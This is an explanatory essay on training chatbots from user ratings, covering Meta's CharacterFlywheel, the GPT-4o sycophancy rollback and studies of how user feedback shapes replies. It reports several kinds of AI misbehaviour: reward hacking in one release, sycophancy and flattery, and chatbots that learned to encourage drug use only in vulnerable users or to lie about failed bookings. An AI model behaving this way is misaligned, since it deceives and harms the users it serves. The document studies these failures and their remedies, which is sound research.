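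A developer who can't get new ratings quickly can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during fine-tuning, giving more weight to rated replies that the current chatbot has become more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But if the old chatbot never apologised needlessly, reweighting its replies can't teach the classifier that users find needless apologies annoying.

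### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

CharacterFlywheel is the most detailed public account of repeated rounds with real users. It describes the process that Nie and colleagues used for Meta's social chatbots. They built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring.

Each cycle after the launch started with users' conversations with the current version. The team filtered out unsafe and identifying material, removed near-duplicates and balanced the rest so that, for example, no single character could account for more than 3% of the sample. Annotators then compared pairs of replies, some in recorded conversations and some in their own live conversations. The team trained reward models and fine-tuned a chatbot in three stages: imitating high-scoring replies, a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes, and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning started from the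 Llama 3.1 model, the kind of restart that was safest in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

After automatic tests, the best candidate went into a seven-day A/B test, where the new and current versions typically each received 10% of traffic. Nie and colleagues measured engagement breadth (how regularly the average user engaged with the chatbot during the week) and engagement depth (the average amount of use among people who used it at all).

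Depth can be misleading by itself. If half of 100 users send two messages each and half send 20, the average is 11. If 25 of the light users leave, the average rises to 14, although the only change is that the chatbot lost users. Breadth would fall, so developers need both measures.

The table gives the changes with approximate 95% confidence intervals. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the main reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's.

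| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
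| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements. Seven did improve on each measure taken separately, but only six improved on both, and the increase in breadth was statistically significant for five. Better training also doesn't explain all of the gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, which they credit with a 1.7% rise in breadth, as much as that version's whole gain. Still, most releases made people use the chatbot more, so the process is clearly learning something from its data. The tests didn't measure whether the replies became more appropriate.

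### How quickly the reward model aged

Nie and colleagues also tested successive reward models on successive batches of annotators' comparisons. They trained each model on all the comparisons available up to its date. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred in recorded conversations. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
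|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's advantage over chance shrank by about two-thirds on a batch dated 25 days later. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without much loss on the old ones, which further supports pooling all the ratings.

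Each batch probably had peculiarities of its own, such as new features or a different mix of conversations. If the chatbot had instead moved gradually away from the classifier, the September model should have done worse in December than in October, and it didn't. Either way, a reward model that hasn't been trained on the newest replies is a poor guide to them.

The conversations used in fine-tuning also need to be recent. In an A/B test of two chatbots trained from the same starting point, the one fine-tuned on the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth than the one fine-tuned on older conversations.

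### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 looked like the best release so far by one measure. The reward model preferred its replies to version 11's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, the highest figure for any version. On internal traffic, meaning conversations with Meta's own staff and contractors, the figure was only 43.7%. When real users tried it, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. (Their text treats the two win rates as results on different conversations, while a chart caption refers to models trained on different traffic. On either reading, the improvement failed to carry over from one kind of traffic to the other.)

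They responded by deciding that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Although a higher win rate is supposed to be the goal, a limit makes sense if very high scores are more likely to come from the classifier's mistakes.

The 65% limit doesn't fit their results very well. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it on user traffic, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%. Version 12 stands out much more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points. The next largest gap, for version 14, was about 11 points. No exact threshold is secure, because only one version failed and the confidence interval for that failure nearly reaches zero. I would trust a large gap as a warning more than a high win rate.

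A different kind of reward model didn't work as a safeguard here. The team's model for comparing two replies directly picked version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts, a higher rate than for any of the three later versions. It had probably learned the same mistakes, because it was trained on the same comparisons.

### Why users' signals made a poor direct reward

Nie and colleagues found four biases in their classifiers of thumbs-ups and similar signals. The classifiers scored wordy answers above clarifying questions, and their scores depended too much on the kind of conversation and on the user's earlier mood. They also scored flattery and farewells too highly, because people often click as they finish a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Reinforcement learning on such scores would produce a chatbot that asks too few questions and is too flattering,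 and could easily produce needless goodbyes like the ones that followed Meta's training on heart reactions.

A classifier that gets most of its accuracy from the conversation may have learned little about replies. This can be a problem even when training compares several replies to the same message. A bonus for the topic or the user's mood is the same for every reply and cancels out, but the remaining differences could be mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by their standard deviation. The chatbot might also get a higher score by making an ordinary conversation look like a more popular kind, for example by flirting.

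Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team used the classifiers only as extra scores for ranking replies to imitate. The classifiers would also have been little use for detecting such a failure. In a small study, the two classifiers that predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversation mostly agreed with the main reward model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

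### Checks between rounds

Before adding a new batch of ratings to the training data, the developer can measure how well the old classifier predicts them. If accuracy has dropped as much as it did at Meta, from 72.5% to 57.2%, the developer has little reason to trust the rise in score during the last round.

A second classifier should be trained on ratings from different people or on answers to a different question, so that it is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. A developer could train one on users' ratings and the other on paid annotators' judgements of randomly chosen messages. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking disagreement between such models and examining replies that score unusually high but have weak independent support.

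Monitoring style can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. Nie and colleagues check the replies they select for imitation, and they also check the chatbot's own style after each stage of training. They noticed excessive emoji use around version 12 and changed their annotation guidelines and data, though the figures in their appendix show no clear jump at that point.

A feature can become more common during training even if it is removed from the text the reward model scores. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns. They therefore also clean the conversations used in training, which reduced overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60% in live use.

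A chatbot's habit can also outlast the reward that created it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often because a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up in its responses at about 78 times the rate in other responses.

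The habit still spread to GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, since its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI identified the faulty signal by comparing training outputs that contained the words with outputs that didn't. A growing tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way and would be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which are harmless and easy to search for.

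Live tests are still necessary, and they should measure something other than the signal used in training. If a developer trains a chatbot to attract thumbs-ups, an increase in thumbs-ups shows that the training worked, but not that the replies improved. Meta could detect version 12's failure because it trained mainly on annotators' preferences and tested how much people used the chatbot. To test appropriateness, a developer could ask a random sample of users of the old and new versions whether particular messages were appropriate, and have annotators judge random messages without knowing which version wrote them. Some users should stay on the old version for more than a week, because people may take longer than that to tire of a style they liked at first.

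## When users approve of replies that are bad for them

A classifier can correctly predict how users will rate a reply even when the rating is a poor guide to what is good for them. Suppose someone has shouted at their sister over dinner and asks a chatbot whether they were wrong. The chatbot could reply that anyone would have snapped, or it could acknowledge the provocation and suggest an apology. If users prefer the first reply, a classifier that predicts ratings perfectly will score it higher, and training will make it more common. Fresh ratings don't solve this problem, though they can repair a classifier that mispredicts users' ratings.

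Let $c$ be the classifier's score for a reply, $r$ the average rating that users would give it, and $v$ its real value to them, all on the same scale. The score's error is

$$c - v = (c - r) + (r - v)$$

More ratings, cleaner labels and further rounds of training can shrink $c - r$ but don't reduce $r - v$, the gap between approval and benefit. Choosing replies with high scores tends to favour those where this gap is large.

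Most research on this problem concerns sycophancy, telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. It is still unclear how much of the tendency comes from that training and how much from pretraining text.

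### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

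This account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the data directly, which is plausible but goes further than OpenAI's evidence. According to the essay, restoring the old version didn't end the harm, since GPT-4o still appears to have been a major factor in users' delusions and in some suicides.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly gone well. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures partly overlapped with the signal OpenAI had just added to training, and a more sycophantic chatbot could easily do well on all three. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes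 how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

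OpenAI first admitted in a short statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer statement a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

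### What affirming advice does to people

The GPT-4o episode showed that users can approve of a sycophantic chatbot, but not how the chatbot affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such effects experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first checked how common the behaviour was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of the chosen posts, the community had ruled against the writer. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. The community can be wrong, but it is unlikely to be wrong in half of them. Newer models may do better, since Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next.

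Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

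| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the reply's quality | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

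Sycophantic replies made people more confident that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet people rated these replies higher and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. A classifier trained on these ratings would learn to score sycophantic replies higher, and would be correctly predicting the ratings when it did so.

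Asking users a more specific question, such as whether a reply was honest, might not help much. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so ratings of honesty could be biased in the same way.

An important gap in the experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Participants received either affirmation or disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from sycophancy making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they did later. Even so, the pattern was the same in all three experiments and held after controlling for participants' personality, demographics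 and attitudes to AI.

### What Claude's users approved of

Anthropic has looked for the same conflict in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations that could be disempowering, meaning that they could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one cluster of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them.

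The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions.

The researchers also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise only because users rate some subjects, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as coding.

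This is weaker evidence than an experiment because a thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who treat Claude as an authority may also rate it highly regardless of what it tells them. Most of these conversations had only the potential to do harm.

Some conversations contained signs that harm had actually occurred. When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements and seemed to regret it, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average. One group of about 50 users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and afterwards made remarks such as "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-ups than average, even though some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of that belief.

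### Learning which users to manipulate

Sycophancy towards everyone is fairly easy to notice. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user ratings can also produce a chatbot that behaves badly only with the people who will reward it for doing so.

They repeatedly fine-tuned a small Llama model with KTO, the method for learning from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. There were four kinds of conversation, each with a different temptation:

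| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
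| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of its advice on trying something harmful. It still began behaving badly within a few rounds of further training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the bad behaviour too.

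In these first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk because many real people would prefer a chatbot that helps them resist a relapse. Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users independent, so that they gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The rest were vulnerable users, either gullible or over-dependent, who rated it highly. Each conversation opened with background that hinted at the user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background didn't describe these users as gullible, so it could evidently use other cues.

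Fine-tuning can teach a chatbot to encourage drug use even if only a small minority of users approve, provided it can tell who they are. If it couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would please 2% of them and displease 98%, and training would suppress it. But the solution to the KL-penalised objective applies to each conversation separately, however rare that kind of conversation is. Suppose a vulnerable user's messages reveal that they would score encouragement 1 and caution 0, and that the original chatbot would encourage them only 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the ideal solution encourages them 36% of the time. For a user with the opposite preferences, the figure falls to about 0.02%. The chatbot would learn this pattern more slowly because vulnerable users are rare, but the reward for encouraging each of them would be just as high.

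Ordinary tests can also miss this pattern. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users would barely change either. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect replies from the conversations used in training, since other prompts may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

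These users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the advice scenario in particular is unrealistic, because users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. The results show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how often real ratings can be exploited this way, though ratings from Claude's users suggest that some can.

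### Should approval be a reward at all?

Williams and colleagues write that companies want to train on users' ratings because the ratings are free to collect, a chatbot that pleases users is good for business, and the data can help adapt replies to each person. Han and colleagues' case for using users' signals at Meta was less commercial, since they doubted that expert annotators share ordinary users' priorities. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments also suggest that users know things nobody else does.

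There is also a moral argument against overriding users' ratings. Doing so requires someone to decide that users are wrong about their own interests, and *Who's in Charge?* warns that a chatbot that replaces users' value judgements with its own, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them too. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others.

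Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the InstructGPT paper, took the opposite view after the GPT-4o update. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model trained on users' reactions will learn to exploit users, whereas training on mathematics problems may teach it to cheat at mathematics.

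A chatbot can also fool paid annotators, but it usually has no information about the one who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user's messages, however, may reveal their loneliness, their politics and what they hope to hear. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert similarly suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

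I think Lowe is right to object to using thumbs-ups as a direct reward, but his argument is much weaker against using them to find problems. A developer can have annotators examine replies that drew complaints, or compare conversations that users loved with ones they merely accepted, without training the chatbot to seek approval. Nie and colleagues at Meta came closer to this by using predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate.

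OpenAI has been less specific about its current practice. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain whether thumbs ratings still served as a reward. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers warned that optimising for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently train chatbots to undermine users' long-term empowerment.

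### Delaying the rating

If people approve of bad advice because they haven't yet seen its consequences, an obvious remedy is to ask them later. The user who shouted at their sister may love the sympathetic reply that evening but change their mind after she hasn't spoken to them for a month. Users' ratings of Claude seem to support this, since approval was low among people who had acted on its advice and regretted it.

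But this evidence is partly circular. The researchers identified regretted actions from what users wrote in the conversation, so they selected people who were already unhappy. They missed users who regretted an action but never told Claude, and users who did something unwise and felt fine about it.

Delaying the rating also wouldn't help people who have adopted a false belief and still hold it. In the random sample of Claude conversations, 0.048% showed signs of this, compared with 0.018% that showed signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values. If those rates are roughly right, the harm that a later rating would miss is more than twice as common as the harm it might catch. Both rates are probably too low, possibly by different proportions.

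The delay also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the advice experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rated later messages after acting on the chatbot's suggestion. They had enjoyed the harmful activity and hadn't yet suffered for it, so their ratings encouraged worse advice. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether this would help or make manipulation more effective.

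Measuring whether people come back is easier than surveying them, and OpenAI pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. However, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so a high return rate could just as well be a sign of sycophancy. Asking later about the outcome, such as whether the user and their sister are speaking again, would probably be more informative than a return visit or a late thumbs-up.

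### Counting only complaints

Another proposal is to train only on thumbs-downs. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and dislikes from BlenderBot's users were also more informative than their likes. If thumbs-ups earned no reward, the chatbot might learn to flatter less.

Penalizing complaints also rewards replies that avoid them, even if the score ignores thumbs-ups. Suppose users dislike 15% of replies that suggest an apology and 5% of replies that take their side, and the original chatbot gives each kind half the time. If the score is minus the chance of a dislike, taking the user's side scores 0.10 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of taking the user's side by $e^{0.10/0.05}$, or 7.4, so the chatbot sides with the user 88% of the time.

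The booking experiment shows how this can lead to deception. The simulated users couldn't see the booking system, and they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. The chatbot learned to avoid admitting it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, sometimes it asked for more information as though nothing had happened, and sometimes it questioned whether the user should travel. Williams and colleagues rewarded good ratings as well as punishing bad ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complaints, but punishing honest reports of failure would by itself create the same incentive.

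Thumbs-downs would be safer to train on if the developer first checked what caused them. The developer could then count complaints about real mistakes against the reply and send complaints about honest error messages to the team that maintains the booking system.

### Penalising sycophancy

A developer can keep the ratings and add a separate score that is lower for sycophantic replies. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5, scoring its replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and making the score part of the reward. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, OpenAI reported significant progress in minimising sycophancy. Adding a separate score is probably the most practical remedy, because it targets sycophancy directly and preserves the useful part of the ratings.

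However, the penalty must target the content of replies rather than their tone. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warm replies and machine-like ones had much the same effect on participants' judgements when their content was the same. Removing compliments and exclamation marks would therefore make a chatbot sound less sycophantic without solving the problem. A user may also take a reply as approval when it contains no praise, for example if they say they plan to read their partner's messages and the chatbot simply explains how.

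Personal advice also has no answer key. A developer could instead describe the same quarrel between two sisters from each one's point of view and check whether the chatbot sides with whoever is asking. If it tells both sisters that they were right, at least one of the replies is probably sycophantic. The developer would also need to include cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a chatbot could avoid every sycophancy penalty by disagreeing with everyone.

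Even a perfect penalty on sycophancy would leave some of the harm. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", since many users actively ask Claude to make decisions for them. For example, a user may later regret sending a break-up message that a chatbot drafted at their request, even though drafting it involved no flattery.

### Rules that outrank approval

The final remedy is to write rules for what the chatbot must not do and to ensure that good ratings can't outweigh them, as they could if the scores were combined in a weighted sum.

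Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o mini, read each training conversation and veto harmful ones, however well the user had rated them. In one variant GPT-4o mini followed a written set of principles, and in another it rated harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. A third variant used the vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no variant was clearly best. Vetoes stopped the booking chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to classify as harmful.

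The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-style talk and political discussion, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones left in. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. The team also mixed general safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-style talk, though they improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. This is worse than an obvious failure because the improved results falsely reassure the developer.

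General principles may also be too vague to help. Anthropic's researchers tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the reward model was used to select among them. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The classification of replies was noisy, but better replies were often available and the reward model didn't consistently choose them. The researchers therefore recommend explicitly training reward models to favour replies that empower users.

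More specific rules have had better results. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's own standard by 65% to 80%. The figure is only as meaningful as that standard, but experts on distress are better placed to set one than users giving a thumbs-up.

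OpenAI has also adopted a rule that ChatGPT should help users think through personal decisions, such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, instead of giving an answer. Such a rule will probably lower approval somewhat, since Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they left judgements of this kind to Claude. The developer has to expect that drop and not count it against the rule, or the next A/B test will look like a good reason to remove it.

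## What a single average score hides

Even if every user could judge perfectly what was good for them, a single score per reply would still hide disagreement between users. Suppose a user writes that their father is in hospital. Reply A offers religious comfort, and reply B suggests practical steps, such as ringing the ward for news. Of the people who might write this message, 60% are religious and find A appropriate with probability 0.9, while 40% are secular and find it appropriate with probability 0.2. Both groups find B appropriate with probability 0.6.

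A's average approval is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, slightly higher than B's 0.60. A classifier that can't distinguish religious users from others will learn these averages, and a system that sends the highest-scoring reply will send A to everyone.

| What the system sends | Approval, religious users | Approval, secular users | Approval, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
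| B to everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A to religious users, B to secular users | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Choosing A over B raises the average score by two percentage points but lowers the score among secular users by 40. Matching the reply to the user would be far better than giving everyone A or B, but the classifier doesn't have the information to do it.

### Who rates, and how strongly they feel

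The averages also depend on which users give ratings. If secular users rate half as often as religious ones, A's observed average becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.725$$

B's average stays at 0.60, so A now seems well ahead, although nobody has changed their mind. If secular users instead rated over 12.5% more often than religious users, B would have the higher average.

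Yes/no ratings also don't measure how strongly users feel. Suppose a response is worth 1 point to each user who rates it yes and −1 to each user who rates it no. A is then worth 0.24 on average and B 0.20. Now suppose the secular users who dislike A find it so hurtful that it is worth −5 to each of them. A's average value drops to −1.04, but the ratings don't change, so the classifier still prefers A.

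A finer scale can record some of what a single average score hides. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", partly to capture how strongly they felt.

### Mean approval and the Borda count

Religion is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the model's input. A rater's income, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following can also be hidden context. A model that gives each reply one score has to combine the opinions of people in different hidden contexts, and how it combines them depends on the kind of feedback.

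Training on yes/no ratings gives mean approval, the average used so far. Training on comparisons between two replies, as in standard RLHF, gives a different ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins:

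$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where $m$ is the number of replies and $P(a \text{ beats } b)$ is the share of people who pick $a$ over $b$.

Adding reply C, a vaguer version of B, shows how the rankings can differ. Religious users find C appropriate with probability 0.5 and secular users with probability 0.4. Suppose that people who compare two replies always pick the one their group approves of more often. A then beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, while B beats A in only 40% but beats C every time.

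| Reply | Approval, religious users | Approval, secular users | Mean approval | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Reply A has the highest mean approval, but reply B has the highest Borda count. Without reply C, A would rank first on both measures. Adding C, which nobody prefers to B, therefore changes which reply the reward model scores highest, so a developer who trains on comparisons has to think about which replies to include.

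People can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If religious users falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50, leaving A in first place with 0.60. Mean approval has the same weakness. If secular users said no to A every time, its average would fall to 0.54, and B would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons of replies. Most of these customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users a little but greatly harms the students who need it. If the chatbot had been trained on the average value of each reply across students, it would have mentioned the grant.

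Yes/no ratings might do better than comparisons here, because a high-income student could find the grant irrelevant without calling the reply inappropriate. But mean approval isn't the same as average value, as the hurtful version of A shows. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

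The two kinds of feedback can produce the same ranking. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, a model fitted to comparisons usually ranks replies by their average value. The rankings can differ when some replies divide people much more than others, as A does.

### What social choice theory proves

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows why reply C's influence is hard to eliminate. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and avoid giving one person total control. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of ratings, because they use more than rankings, but averaging assumes that one person's yes is worth as much as another's.

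A newer result concerns how much value comparisons can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define an alignment method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. They put each reply's value to each user between 0 and 1, and assume that a user picks reply $a$ over reply $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_a - u_b))$. Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the replies' values to that user, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\kappa$ is how reliably people choose the reply they value more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

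$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

however many users take part. The limit is about 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 2.5 when $\kappa$ is 5.

The proof relies on a population in which a few people care a lot and many care a little. Let $\kappa$ be 5. Suppose 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special reply and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so the special reply wins about half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The comparisons therefore can't identify the special reply, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

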